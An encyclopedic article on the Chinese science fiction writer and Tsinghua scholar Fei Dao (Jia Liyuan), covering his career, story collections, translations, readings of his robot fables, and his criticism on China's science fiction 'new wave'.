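# Fei Dao (Jia Liyuan): science fiction writer and literary scholar

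## From environmental engineering to a post in literature: the career

Fei Dao (飞氘) is the pen name of Jia Liyuan, a Chinese science fiction writer and literary scholar who teaches in the Department of Chinese Language and Literature at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He was born in Chifeng, Inner Mongolia, in 1983, and is one of the "post-80s" writers, the usual Chinese label for authors born in the 1980s. He first trained as an environmental engineer and published his first story as an undergraduate. He has since published six collections of short fiction as Fei Dao. He publishes his scholarship as Jia Liyuan, and his main scholarly work so far is a 2021 monograph on science fiction from the last years of the Qing dynasty.

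### Rejected campus stories and a first sale

Fei Dao discovered science fiction through *Science Fiction World* (科幻世界), a Chengdu magazine that sells mostly to school and university students and where many Chinese science fiction writers first published. Fei Dao (2025) recalled in *The Storytelling Robot*, a translated story with an interview attached, that he began reading the magazine at 16 or 17 for its imagination and novelty. He already wanted to be an author, but not of science fiction. It seemed to require scientific knowledge, and he thought he could only admire it from outside.

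Like other post-80s beginners, Fei Dao wrote stories about young people at school, but he could not get them published. In 2002 he enrolled in environmental engineering at Beijing Normal University. While there, he wrote a science fiction story on the side and sent it to *Science Fiction World* without much hope. The magazine printed it in December 2003, in his second year. SF Encyclopedia's *Fei Dao* gives the title as "Pixie li de jujishou", or "The Sniper in Leather Shoes". A second acceptance about a year later persuaded him to carry on.

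Fei Dao names "Tower of Babylon", by the American writer Ted Chiang, as an early influence, and does not credit his engineering degree. In the story, builders raise a tower until they break through the sky and come out on something like a seabed. He learned from it that science fiction "doesn't have to be just about technology". He had not tried writing it before because he thought it did.

His pen name also dates from his younger days. He first wrote it 飞刀, "flying dagger", because he thought it sounded cool. He later replaced the second character with 氘, which is pronounced the same but means deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen. Alec Ash, a journalist and translator who interviewed him in 2013, joked in *Stranger than Science Fiction* that the new character made the name seem less like a teenager's invention. When an American research centre called him "Dao", Stember objected in *Center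 for Science and the Imagination* that nobody could sensibly split the name.

### Degrees and posts

Paper Republic's *Fei Dao*, a profile from a collective of translators of Chinese literature, has him switching from engineering to the literature department's science fiction programme at Beijing Normal, "the only such major in the country". The switch came between degrees and not in the middle of one. The dates that Tsinghua University's *Jia Liyuan* supplies run as follows:

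| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | Bachelor's degree, environmental engineering | Beijing Normal University |
| 2007–2010 | Master's degree, literature | Beijing Normal University |
| 2010–2015 | Doctorate, Chinese literature | Tsinghua University |
| 2015–2017 | Postdoctoral researcher | Beijing Normal University |
| 2017– | Associate professor | Tsinghua University |

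Science fiction was a young subject in Chinese universities when Jia took it up. According to Science and Technology Daily (2024), the writer Wu Yan started China's first university course in it and went on to supervise master's and doctoral students, some of whom now teach at universities and supervise students of their own. Jia, like Wu, moved from fandom into a university department.

He began publishing criticism at the end of his master's degree. The earliest article that Tsinghua University lists appeared in 2010 in the journal *Southern Cultural Forum*, and essays on Liu Cixin and Han Song, two of the leading living writers in the genre, followed over the next two years. Most of his work on the late Qing came later. In 2016 the China Postdoctoral Science Foundation funded a project of his on the subject, and in 2017 the National Social Science Fund supported his work collecting and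 studying modern theories of science fiction through its scheme for young scholars. Tsinghua University also lists a much larger project from 2012, a history of twentieth-century Chinese science fiction. Jia was then two years into his doctorate, so he was presumably a member of the team and not its leader.

The first course he taught at Tsinghua was in writing science fiction, and every student has to finish a story by the end of the semester. Most of them come from other subjects and don't plan to become writers, so he spends little time on technique, he explained in an interview, EU-China International Literary Festival's *Chinese science fiction is a part of China’s modernization project*. Instead, the class reads and argues about Chinese and foreign classics, looking at how a writer builds a self-consistent world or runs a thought experiment. He doubts that a teacher's own experience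 and skill matter much. He thinks the teacher needs to get students to set themselves a goal and then check that they are really working at it. He believes beginners will find most of the technical answers for themselves if they have short classics to imitate. He himself learned to write by reading a magazine.

Published accounts disagree about his rank and even his employer. The author page of the EU-China International Literary Festival, where he spoke in 2022, calls him an assistant professor. This is a translation error. In the festival's bilingual programme, the EU Delegation to China's *The 7th EU-China International Literary Festival* (2022), the Chinese biography gives his title as 副教授 (associate professor), but the English text beneath it has "Assistant Professor". Tsinghua's own listing confirms that he is an associate professor, and nothing in it suggests a full professorship.

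The other error, that he teaches at Beijing Normal University, has lasted longer. It appears in the introduction to the PDF of the interview feature, Fei Dao and Ash's *The Storytelling Robot* (2025). The web version now says Tsinghua, but the magazine's contributor page, China Books Review's *Fei Dao*, still has the old wording. All three credit him with four story collections. That was his total from 2016 to 2018, and his postdoctoral post at Beijing Normal ended in 2017, so most likely Ash wrote the note in 2016 or 2017 and the magazine reused it. The SF Encyclopedia entry, last updated in September 2022, is even further out of date and still describes him as a doctoral candidate.

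### Guo Jingming's company and the six collections

In December 2012, while Fei Dao was working on his doctorate, Guo Jingming's publishing company signed him and another science fiction writer, Baoshu. Guo, also born in 1983, was the dominant commercial figure of the post-80s generation of writers. 張's *「八〇後」作家の出版研究*, a Japanese-language study of how these writers publish, describes him as a novelist who also edited several magazines in book form, ran two culture companies in Shanghai and had just begun directing films. Guo's own field was youth literature. Fei Dao had failed to sell campus stories as a teenager, and he joined Guo's company as a science fiction writer instead.

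Paper Republic says that young readers often like post-80s authors as much for their image as for their fiction, and considers Fei Dao unusual among these authors for his serious attention to Chinese society.

The six collections came from six different publishers.

| Year | Title | Publisher | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | *Innocence and What It Fabricates* (纯真及其所编造的) | Shanghai People's Publishing House | The first collection |
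| 2013 | *The Storytelling Robot* (讲故事的机器人) | Hope Publishing House | The title story is about a robot that entertains a king |
| 2013 | *China's Sci-Fi Blockbuster* (中国科幻大片) | Tsinghua University Press | A tribute to Lu Xun and Italo Calvino |
| 2016 | *The Long Journey to Death* (去死的漫漫旅途) | Changjiang Literature & Art Press | Shares its title with a 2006 story that Fei Dao adapted for the screen |
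| 2018 | *Four and a Half* (四部半) | Writers Publishing House | Short fiction |
| 2020 | *Records of the Milky Way* (银河闻见录) | Huacheng Publishing House | Short fiction |

SF Encyclopedia dates *The Storytelling Robot* to 2012. Tsinghua University and China Books Review both have 2013, which is the better date.

Fei Dao has said more about *China's Sci-Fi Blockbuster* than about any of his other collections. He told the festival interviewer that it honours Lu Xun's *Old Tales Retold* and Calvino's *Cosmicomics*. Lu Xun, the most influential Chinese writer of the early twentieth century, reworked old legends in his book, while Calvino's is a set of tall stories about the origins of the universe. Han Song wrote that a reader may notice the collection's ridicule first but will remember its sadness, and he compared its heroes to Don Quixote. Fei Dao's reply was a little more cheerful. He sees heroes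 as people who keep believing they can do something even in great difficulty, and he thinks science fiction is attractive partly because it puts the reader inside the difficulty with them.

### Prizes

Renditions' *Notes on Authors* (2012) records that Fei Dao's film script of "A Long Journey to Death", his 2006 story, won the second Young Script-writers' Support Programme award in 2009. SF Encyclopedia describes the script as acclaimed and reports that it had not been filmed by 2022.

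The two most important science fiction prizes in China are the Galaxy Award (银河奖) and the Chinese Nebula Award (华语科幻星云奖). *Science Fiction World* organises the Galaxy Award, which grew out of a story contest that the magazine planned around 1985 with another periodical, *Wisdom Tree*. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, *Wisdom Tree* folded before anyone had won, and *Science Fiction World* continued alone. Wu Yan won the first prize, and more than 200 people have won the award since. Wu founded the Chinese Nebula Award in 2010 with Dong Renwei and Yao Haijun; it has no connection with the American Nebula.

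Two sets of author biographies list other writers' Galaxy Awards but mention no Galaxy or Chinese Nebula win for Fei Dao. In 2012 Renditions credited Liu Cixin with nine Galaxy Awards and Wang Jinkang, another leading science fiction writer, with ten, but gave Fei Dao only the script prize. In 2022 the EU Delegation to China counted seventeen Galaxies for the novelist He Xi and seven for Xia Jia, a near contemporary of Fei Dao who is also an academic. Its English text on Fei Dao refers to "multi-award-winning collections" without naming an award. These omissions don't rule out a nomination or an award in a minor category, but biographers who counted other writers' Galaxies so carefully would probably have mentioned one of his. The phrase is best not relied on until a year and a title can be found for an award.

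### Translations

Translations of Fei Dao's work began to appear abroad while he was still a student, and have since included both fiction and criticism.

| Date | Work | Language and place | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2012 | "A Story of the End of the World" (2006) | Italian, in the anthology *ALIA* | Not identified |
| November 2012 | "The Demon's Head" (2007) | English, in *Renditions* | David Hull |
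| March 2013 | Essay on Han Song | English, in *Science Fiction Studies* | Joel Martinsen |
| By 2015; April 2016 | "An End of Days Story" | English, on the Anthill website, then at Paper Republic | Alec Ash |
| April 2017 | "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" (2014) | English, in *Clarkesworld* | Ken Liu |
| March 2018 | Essay on the late Qing novel *The New Era* | English, in *Science Fiction Studies* | Nathaniel Isaacson |
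| February 2019 | "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" and an essay | English, in *Broken Stars* | Ken Liu |
| 2020 | "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" | Japanese, German, Russian and Spanish | Not identified |
| September 2020 | "The Storytelling Robot" | German, in the anthology *Quantenträume* | Not identified |
| October 2021 | "Legend of the Giant" | English, in *Clarkesworld* | Ken Liu |
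| September 2025 | "The Storytelling Robot" | English, in *China Books Review* | Alec Ash |

Fei Dao first appeared prominently in English in *Renditions*, a translation magazine from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Its 2012 double issue, *Chinese Science Fiction*, guest-edited by the scholar Mingwei Song, set late Qing stories beside contemporary ones. Fei Dao was then writing contemporary science fiction and would soon study the late Qing work. His story in the issue, "The Demon's Head", is about a warlord's surviving brain. It later reappeared in the anthology *The Reincarnated Giant*, according to Big Sky Library's list of the contents.

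Ken Liu, the American novelist and translator, brought Fei Dao a wider audience. Tangent Online's *Clarkesworld #127, April 2017*, a review of that issue of the American science fiction magazine, named the tall-tales story as the reviewer's favourite. Liu then included it in *Broken Stars*, an anthology of contemporary Chinese science fiction that Wolfe (2019), in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews Broken Stars, Edited by Ken Liu*, dates to February 2019. The contents Liu (2019) announced for the book also include an essay by Fei Dao, "Science Fiction: Embarrassing No More". Author Wars' *爱吹牛的机器人*, from a bibliographic database, lists translations of the story into four more languages in 2020, the year after *Broken Stars*, which suggests that foreign editions of the anthology included it. Liu's most recent translation of a Fei Dao story is "Legend of the Giant", which *Clarkesworld* also issued as a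 recording, Fei Dao's *Legend of the Giant by Fei Dao (audio)* (2021).

The two robot stories are separate works but easy to confuse. The 2022 festival programme cites 爱吹牛的机器人, literally "the robot who likes to boast", in its Chinese text and *The Storytelling Robot* in its English text. Liu translated the story about the boasting robot, and Ash translated *The Storytelling Robot*, about a robot that serves a king. Ash's translation appeared under the name Fei Dao in the China Channel of the *Los Angeles Review of Books* before *China Books Review* published it.

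The record is thinner after 2021. Tsinghua University lists no story collection after *Records of the Milky Way* and no scholarly book after the monograph. In September 2022 Fei Dao took part in an online conversation titled "From Ants to Robots" with Bernard Werber, the French author of the *Ants* novels. In September 2025 *China Books Review* introduced him to its readers with a story and an interview from twelve years earlier.

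## Stories about robots, a warlord's brain and the end of the world

"The Storytelling Robot", which *China Books Review* printed in 2025, is a good place to start with Fei Dao's fiction. It is a few pages long and reads like a fairy tale, but the plot depends on a small problem in logic.

### "The Storytelling Robot"

A king cares for nothing but stories. He keeps storytellers at his palace and exiles each of them when they run out, until nobody dares to tell him anything. So he orders the cleverest scientists in the land to build a storytelling machine. They load it with every story in the world, and in time it tells him them all. One night it starts a story about a famous thief, then one about a king who has a pig for a son, but the king has heard both. He asks whether it could make one up.

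The scientists enlarge the robot's brain and teach it that it can invent things that don't exist. Its first invention is dreadful, but they are delighted. The robot then analyses all the stories it knows and derives a mathematical model of what makes a story good. In Fei Dao and Ash's English version, only the robot can understand this model. The Chinese text, which the Confucius Institute at the University of Milan has put online, is more exact. There Fei Dao calls the model the "law of stories" (故事定律), and only the robot can find approximate solutions to it, so each story it tells falls slightly short of the law by an amount the robot can measure.

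Pleased with the first good result, the king orders the robot to tell him only the best stories from then on. For a long time this works well for everybody. When the king is cheerful, the robot tells him a sad story, and he feels so sorry for the characters that he issues decrees to ease his subjects' burdens. When he is angry, it tells him a funny one, and his ministers can relax. It always begins with "Once upon a time" and ends with "That is all, your Majesty."

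But the king starts to notice that the stories are alike, and one night, in a foul mood, he demands the most marvellous story in the world. After a long silence the robot begins. In its story, a king has made an invincible army out of the sharpest material there is. The army conquers everything except one last city, whose king has built a wall out of the hardest material there is. The soldiers raise their spears and charge at the wall, and the robot stops there. For the first time, it has two endings that come equally close to the ideal.

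Chinese readers will recognise the set-up from an old parable, in which a man sells spears that can pierce anything and shields that nothing can pierce, and a bystander asks what happens if he tries one on the other. The Chinese word for "contradiction", 矛盾, combines the words for "spear" and "shield". The robot's premise is that the army is invincible and the wall unbreakable, so the ending contradicts half of it whether the wall holds or falls.

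The king tells the robot to give him both endings. It refuses, because its duty is to find the one perfect story. He then orders it to go on with either. A less literal machine might pick one at random, since the endings are equally good, but the robot takes its standing order to require a single winner. It can't obey the new order without breaking the old one, and its eyes go dark. By morning the scientists have repaired it, and they advise the king not to give it contradictory orders again. The Chinese word they use is 矛盾, a pun that links the robot's breakdown to the subject of its story. Ash's "mutually contradictory" is accurate, but the pun can't be kept in English.

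The scientists are afraid to repair the robot by deleting the old order, because its memories are so interwoven that all the stories might be lost too. They have found the part of the memory that holds the unfinished story, but they can read only gibberish from it. They also warn the king against forcing the robot to violate some firm principle it has. In the English version, this principle "arose unexpectedly" from the robot's own processing power, which makes the robot more like a person who has arrived at a conviction. In the Chinese version, the robot seems to have taken the principle in from outside, and it sets off the strongest electrical potential in the machine. That is closer to the robots of the American writer Isaac Asimov, which obey built-in laws and can seize up when two of them conflict. Fei Dao told Ash that he had read Asimov.

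The king calls the scientists useless and offers a reward to anyone who can finish the story. Many people try, and some do it well, but he only wants the ending inside the robot. Over the years, the king becomes gentler and the robot becomes more human, and they take to chatting, since the king has no friends at court. Fei Dao marks the change by having the king address the robot with the respectful 您 instead of 你, the ordinary "you". Ash's translation also marks a change with pronouns. Its narrator calls the robot "it" until the breakdown and "he" afterwards, while the Chinese uses "he" throughout.

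One evening the king asks whether the robot has decided yet. This time, instead of talking about calculation, it tells him that it can't make up its mind, and that it suffers because choosing one ending means giving up the other. "You truly are an artist," the king replies, and he lies down and never gets up. Close to death, he asks once more. The robot thinks there could be a third ending. The king shakes his head and answers that the story doesn't need one, or, in the Chinese, that perhaps it doesn't.

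The old king's will covers everything except the robot. The new king, a diligent ruler who prefers sport to stories, decrees out of respect for the old king that nobody has the right to know the ending. The scientists had once been unwilling to change a single order for fear of losing the stories. Now they wipe the robot's memory, losing all of them, and put it in a museum cabinet. Fei Dao opens his own story with "Once upon a time" and closes it with "That is all, your Majesty", so the reader has been in the king's place throughout and doesn't learn the ending either.

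### "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales"

Fei Dao's other robot story, "Tall Tales", also has a king who gives a robot an order about stories, which helps explain why catalogues confuse the titles. The stories otherwise have little in common. The first robot stays in the palace and tries to please one listener, while the robot in "Tall Tales" wanders the universe learning to lie. "Tall Tales" is also several times longer, at about 8,000 words in Ken Liu's translation. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022), a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, quotes many of its main passages.

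The story begins with an old king who has unified the world and never told a lie, and his son, who lies constantly. At his father's deathbed the son shows restraint, by his standards, and promises only to conquer "something even more terrifying than the sun". His subjects come to call him the "Bullshit King". The name annoys him, so he decides to find a bigger liar, since, according to Quick Sip Reviews' *Quick Sips* (2017), nobody will much care about the second-greatest liar in the world.

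The new king inherits the robot he uses for this purpose, although Tangent Online says he creates it. His father left an army of robot soldiers, fearless and loyal to each king in turn, and scientists choose one of them. The inheritance matters to the joke because the soldier has the old king's honesty, which the new king orders it to abandon. It must lie shamelessly until it becomes "an unprecedented master of bullshit". That will save the king and give the robot "absolute freedom", though it would gain this freedom by following orders. The robot is extremely literal at first. When the king tells it to listen carefully, it strains to catch every hum in the air and can't decode any of it.

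No classroom can teach this skill, so the robot goes out into the world. It keeps company with lunatics, spreads chaos and gains some notoriety. According to Quick Sip Reviews, it encounters talking cats with enormous cigarettes, language trees and drunks. Many of the people it meets are running from death, each with a different strategy, and they give the robot advice. It listens but sticks to its mission. It also angers a group of men in a bar and Death himself.

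Later the robot joins the crew of a spaceship and falls into a black hole, where it finds more than five moles of secrets (a mole is about 6 × 10²³) from nine trillion species. It climbs out and wants to discuss them seriously. Although it is under orders to lie, it is now telling the truth, but everyone takes the secrets for made-up stories. The robot consults artists and poets and concludes, in a line quoted by Wolfe, that it is "necessary to disguise the truth in the form of ridiculous stories".

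The robot still has to get home. Someone by a fire offers it "eternal peace" if it will stay, but it refuses to give up while there is a single ray of hope. It runs 256 verification routines and 97,466,000,000,000,000 calculations to determine whether it can really go back as the unsurpassed master of bullshit. This uses up nearly all its energy, and it answers, "Yes, Your Majesty."

When it does return, it is the Bullshit King as a boy, when he was still a prince. The prince had fallen into a hole in the woods, and afterwards he began to tell his wild stories. In the closing lines the child complains that adults never take children seriously and will say he made it all up. He says that someday they will know he was telling the truth, and that until then he doesn't mind if they call him a liar, as long as they enjoy the stories and laugh.

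Nummi finds this merging of robot and human a leap in the narrative, but Fei Dao seems to have prepared for it fairly well. The hole in the woods matches the black hole, and the adults who don't believe the boy match the people who didn't believe the robot. If the boy is telling the truth, then the "compulsive liar" of the opening pages may not have been lying, and the king was sending himself away when he sent the robot.

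### Is it a story about artificial intelligence?

Nummi reads the story as a picture of AI that people can no longer explain. The king tells the robot what result he wants but not how to get it. Engineers do much the same in machine learning, where a program improves by working through examples. Nummi compares the robot to language programs trained on the text of the internet, except that the robot has the whole universe to learn from. Such programs become so complex that people can't follow how they reach their answers, and engineers call them "black boxes". The black hole, after which the plot becomes most fantastical, may symbolize this. A black box can still be useful, and the robot likewise helps people it meets with questions they couldn't have answered alone.

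Wolfe thinks the story's real subject is the defence of bullshit, which he extends to a defence of imaginative writing in general. He doesn't consider it really a robot story, since the robot "might as well be a magical automaton". He groups it with other stories in *Broken Stars* about the power of writing, including one by Han Song in which J. D. Salinger's work inspires the North Korean army to conquer the world.

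The text supports Nummi on how the robot learns, since it has a goal, no instructions and an enormous supply of examples. The black box is harder to find. Nobody can see where an unexplainable machine's answers come from, but this robot is eager to explain where it got its secrets, and the reader travels with it and sees much of what it learns. Its problem is that people think it is joking. The child at the end and professional writers of fantastic fiction also struggle to be believed. Wolfe's reading easily accounts for the ending. Author Wars also classes the story as fantasy and "philosophical fantasy", and lists "tricking Death" among its themes.

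Wolfe undersells the robot a little. The command is funny because it is given to an honest soldier who will obey even an order to be dishonest, and the 256 verification routines would be pointless in a magical automaton.

"The Storytelling Robot" fits Nummi's reading better. In that story, only the machine understands its own model. The scientists find the unfinished story in its memory but can't read it, they can't remove one instruction without endangering everything else, and one of them admits that the machine has evolved beyond their understanding. Nummi looked for explicit depictions of AI among the stories in *Broken Stars*, which doesn't include this one, and acknowledges in the thesis that this favoured AI characters over AI systems running in the background.

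Nummi also suggests that people in China seem less worried about black boxes than people in the West, possibly because they are more comfortable with centralised decisions, and that the robot's loyalty fits an underlying belief that machines will be faithful. Nummi grants that outsiders often overrate Chinese trust in the government. The story is weak evidence for these claims. Loyal servants on impossible errands are standard in fairy tales everywhere, and the robot in "The Storytelling Robot" disobeys its king out of loyalty to an earlier order.

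### A dictator without a body, and the end of the world

"The Demon's Head" is closer to conventional science fiction. A foreign scientist keeps the brain of an assassinated warlord alive and finds that, without a body, the notorious dictator has lost his taste for war and would rather talk. According to SF Encyclopedia, this raises the questions of whether a repentant brain is still guilty of what the man did, and whether the belligerence would return if the brain were transplanted into a cloned body. The brain calmly recommends the death penalty. The entry compares the story to Wang Jinkang's bioethical fiction and traces it both to pulp fiction and to an older Chinese tradition of science fiction written to teach. Song (2012), in the *Preface* to the *Renditions* issue that carried the story, reads it more politically, saying that the "evil undead" clearly refers to dictatorship. The two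 readings are in tension, since this undead dictator is polite and remorseful. Song's fits best if the danger lies in the new body and in whoever might supply one.

The other story Ash chose to translate was "An End of Days Story". In his introduction for English readers, printed with the story, he called its style "more fairy-tale than techno-nerd". The quiet humour and deep melancholy of both stories drew him to translate them. The 2006 story that appeared in Italian as "A Story of the End of the World" is probably "An End of Days Story", judging by the titles.

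### Manner and influences

Ash's description fits both robot stories. They have unnamed kings and unmapped countries, and use science mostly to make the jokes precise. Fei Dao gives absurd things exact quantities, and his machines treat figures of speech as instructions. The sadness comes late and with little comment, as when the king's only friend goes into a museum cabinet. Han Song, writing about *China's Sci-Fi Blockbuster*, found in Fei Dao's work a sigh at "the tininess and comicalness of humans", as the EU-China International Literary Festival translates it. Paper Republic notes that he often alternates between fantasy and science fiction, though in "Tall Tales" he hardly separates them.

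Quick Sip Reviews called "Tall Tales" by far the weirdest story in its issue of *Clarkesworld*, and meant it as praise. The reviewer thought the farce was fun and let readers approach the frightening subject of death in a new way.

Nummi finds "Tall Tales" Calvino-like, because it works by theme and variation more than by a continuous plot, and suggests that *The Cyberiad*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, may have inspired its mixture of kings and robots. Fei Dao supports the Calvino comparison at least in general, since he wrote a collection partly in Calvino's honour. It suits the wandering "Tall Tales" much better than "The Storytelling Robot", where each event forces the next. The Lem comparison suits "The Storytelling Robot" better, because *The Cyberiad* contains a tale in which a king commissions three storytelling machines, which is very nearly the opening of Fei Dao's story.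 But Lem is not among the influences Fei Dao named to Ash, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

He did name Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, along with many writers outside science fiction, but he spoke longest about Ted Chiang's "Tower of Babylon". He stressed to Ash that Chiang's world is cyclical. He called it "a very serious science fiction or fantasy story", and apparently felt no need to decide which. "Tall Tales" has a similar shape. The robot travels as far as anyone could and comes out in the childhood of the king who sent it.

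### What he has said about robots

In the online conversation with Bernard Werber on 25 September 2022, Fei Dao used robots to discuss the moral state of human beings, according to the EU-China International Literary Festival's *From Ants to Robots*. He said that people call the present world a human civilisation, but a lot in it is savage. He asked what robots could learn if people handed all of this on to a later robot civilisation, and whether the result would be a new civilisation or "a new form of barbarism". He wanted people to deal with their own problems before technology carries them to the sun or beyond.

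He was asking what sort of teachers people would make, rather than giving a forecast about AI or a view on how anyone should build it. At the same event he said the work of the French novelist Pierre Boulle had deeply impressed him. In Boulle's *Planet of the Apes*, the apes take over from human beings and keep imitating them.

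## The "lonely hidden army": arguing for science fiction as literature

Fei Dao was arguing for science fiction to literary audiences twelve years before he spoke with Werber. In June 2010 Fudan and Harvard universities held a conference in Shanghai on Chinese literature in the first decade of the century. Mo Yan and Yu Hua, two of the country's most celebrated novelists, attended, as did two science fiction writers, Han Song and Fei Dao. Mingwei Song of Wellesley College told The Wire China that the pair were "the awkward outsiders". They had prepared their talks very carefully, and hardly anyone else there knew their genre.

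### An ambush in the wilderness

Fei Dao called his talk "The Lonely Hidden Army" (寂寞的伏兵). 伏兵 means troops waiting in ambush, a sense the English title partly loses. Song (2016), a Chinese article on the poetics of recent science fiction, quotes the central passage from the version that Fei Dao published the next year. The passage compares science fiction to an army lying silently in a wilderness that hardly anyone cares about. When the moment comes, a few fierce generals may charge out from the flank and change the world, or the army may stay where it is, amusing itself and talking to itself, until it dies out. Fei Dao ends the passage like one of his stories, with people of the future finding a mysterious, unfinished weapon in the wilderness. Nobody remembers who forged or wielded it.

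Song later remembered the speakers as a force "ready to clash with the mainstream", but Fei Dao's talk was less confident than that suggests. He discussed defeat at least as much as victory, and in his ending even the weapon is incomplete. This resembles the end of "The Storytelling Robot", where nobody ever hears how the best story turns out.

Song takes the army's obscurity as a fair description of the genre's history. Chinese science fiction flourished briefly several times in the twentieth century, and each new generation had forgotten the last and had to reinvent the genre. He also points out that soldiers hide in order to attack, so the image makes science fiction a rival of mainstream literature as well as a neglected part of it. In the image, only people in the future can see the weapon, and Song wonders whether some parts of Chinese life today are likewise visible only in science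 fiction. This last idea is Song's own, since Fei Dao was describing an overlooked genre and doesn't claim, in the passage Song quotes, that its writers see what others miss.

Song was already reading Chinese science fiction as a hobby when he heard the talk. A friend had sent him Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* in manuscript, and he had disliked it because the opening chapters were about the Cultural Revolution and had little science fiction in them. Two years later he read the published novel and was hooked. While he waited for the third volume, he read around 500 stories by Liu's contemporaries to find out whether Liu was "a lone wolf". He told The Wire China that hearing Han Song and Fei Dao in Shanghai ("That totally got me") and being commissioned to edit the *Renditions* issue turned this hobby into research.

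Han Song's account of the conference circulated on fan sites, and by the end of 2011 at least five Chinese literary journals had run articles or special sections on science fiction. One of them was *Southern Cultural Forum*, where Jia published his first listed article. Han Song and Fei Dao spoke again in October 2010, alongside the writer Pan Haitian. Eric Abrahamsen wrote for Paper Republic (2010) that he had never heard Chinese writers talk so incisively or passionately about the state of the country. He thought perhaps speaking for China had become too heavy a burden for the "serious" authors, while these writers only had to entertain themselves and their readers.

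### The new wave and Fei Dao's place in it

In the essays he wrote after the conference, Song called this writing the "new wave" (新浪潮), a term he borrowed from the history of British and American science fiction to mark it as experimental and subversive. *After 1989* (Song, 2015) explains why he dates the new wave from 1989. Since the late Qing, most Chinese science fiction had been utopian, full of submarines and flying cars in a reformed and powerful China. Song argues that the violent end of the Tiananmen Square protests destroyed much of the idealism behind such stories.

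He counts Liu Cixin's *China 2185*, which Liu began that February, as the first work of the new wave. In it a young engineer scans the brain of the dead Mao Zedong and revives his mind as software. The mind of an ordinary old man, also revived, copies itself millions of times and founds a republic on the internet. The republic lasts 850 years in its own time, or two hours in the outside world, before the government shuts down the network. Song reads the novel as neither glorifying the uprising nor trying to discredit Mao's political legacy. He thinks new-wave writers present both the utopian dream and what is frightening about it, and *A Topology of Hope* (Song, 2021) still approaches contemporary Chinese science fiction this way.

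One example is Han Song's "Regenerated Bricks", in which builders recycle the rubble of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which killed nearly 70,000 people, into intelligent bricks. The rubble contains human remains, and the bricks carry the whispers and weeping of the dead. They become a national triumph and are used to house colonists in space, where the voices can still be heard.

The leaders of the new wave are Liu Cixin, Han Song and Wang Jinkang, whom some people jokingly call "the three generals". Song lists Fei Dao among the other major writers, along with Chen Qiufan, Xia Jia and a few more. In *Chinese SF* (2021), a special issue of the British Science Fiction Association's magazine *Vector*, Regina Kanyu Wang lists the leading post-80s writers as Chen, Baoshu, Zhang Ran and Fei Dao, though her point is that such lists nearly always begin with men. Fei Dao fits Song's definition less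 neatly than the generals do, because they all lived through the Cultural Revolution, whereas he was born seven years after it ended and was a small child in 1989.

Song has used Fei Dao's phrase more than his fiction. In *After 1989* he reads Liu Cixin and Wang Jinkang closely and Han Song more briefly, and mentions Fei Dao only in the list. He opens the 2016 article with the hidden army and keeps coming back to it, but he discusses stories there by Han Song, Liu and Chen Qiufan. The main exception is the *Renditions* issue, in which he included "The Demon's Head" and read it as a story about dictatorship.

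*New wave of Chinese sci-fi takes shape* (Yang, 2026) reports that Song announced a second wave in a video he made for an event in Beijing on 26 March 2026. Song credited the first wave to Liu Cixin, Han Song, Wang Jinkang and others, and described the second as the work of "an entire generation of younger writers" in a "free, nonbinary literary universe". The event featured seven writers, including Chen Qiufan, whom Song had put in the original new wave in 2015, and Baoshu, who signed with Guo Jingming's company alongside Fei Dao. Fei Dao was not among the seven. He belongs with them by age, but his last collection came out in 2020, and Song's remarks leave open which wave he belongs to.

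### "Glorious China" and "Gloomy China"

The subtitle of Fei Dao's published talk refers to the image of China in the science fiction of the new century. As Jia Liyuan, he then wrote an essay on each of the two leading writers: "Glorious China" (2011), on Liu Cixin, and "Gloomy China", on Han Song. *Science Fiction Studies* published "Gloomy China" in English in 2013, three years after he had spoken at the conference as an outsider, in the same issue as an essay on utopias by the critic Song.

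The titles contrast the two writers, and Fei Dao described the difference in his 2013 interview with Ash. He said Han Song is consistently concerned with the catastrophes that modernisation could bring, and gave as examples two books about railways, *Subway* (地铁) and *High-Speed Rail* (高铁). Many Chinese cities were building huge subway systems because having one had become the test of a modern city, so Han Song had "seized on a sensitive point" by choosing the subway.

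The opening of *Subway*, which Song retells, supports this. A civil servant named Wang catches the last train home, and it never stops. His fellow passengers seem asleep or dead, and dwarfish porters load them into glass bottles and carry them off down the tunnel. Wang gets out and tries to warn people, but nobody believes him, and he eventually ends up in a bottle too.

Song and Fei Dao value the book for different reasons. Fei Dao reads the subway as a symbol of where the country is heading. Song thinks the symbols multiply until they no longer stand for anything, and that Han Song ends by presenting reality itself as unknowable. Fei Dao's account is easier to follow and suits the first train ride well, but Song's is a better fit for the last three parts of the book, where Han Song sometimes abandons the plot.

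Writing about Liu Cixin, Fei Dao pointed out that mainstream Chinese fiction is about the countryside or city life, and that very few people in it worry about the fate of humankind or the future of the universe. Liu wants Chinese readers to look up at the sky. In "The Village Teacher" (1999), he starts with a mainstream subject, a few pupils in a poor district, and ties their fate to a war at the centre of the galaxy. Jia (2018) discussed Liu again, in English, in *Chinese People Not Only Live in the World but Grow in the Universe*. The title still refers to the nation, even when it places people in the universe.

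### Children, the nation and the censors

Fei Dao told Ash that science fiction was popular mainly with the young. He said most readers of *Science Fiction World* stopped reading the genre once they graduated and started work, because they thought adults should read something more mature. He considered this a prejudice, since there was plenty of science fiction for adults, but he granted that the magazine was for young readers and felt like it.

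Song traces this prejudice to the socialist literary system, which classed science fiction as a branch of children's literature and expected it to teach science and correct ideology. Some writers attempted more serious work after the Cultural Revolution, until a campaign against "spiritual pollution" stopped them in 1983. Only one science fiction magazine from those years survived. It was later named *Science Fiction World*, and for more than a decade it was the genre's only base.

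Fei Dao answered that Chinese science fiction had been serious from the start, when reformers translated it to bring ordinary people closer to modern knowledge. Liu and Han Song were still writing about serious things in a market that was now commercial. He thought the genre's key theme, however it develops, was how an ancient country and its people move towards the future. Ballentine took up the remark a year later in *Liu Cixin's Wandering Path to Apocalyptic Transcendence* (2014), an honours thesis at Tufts University.

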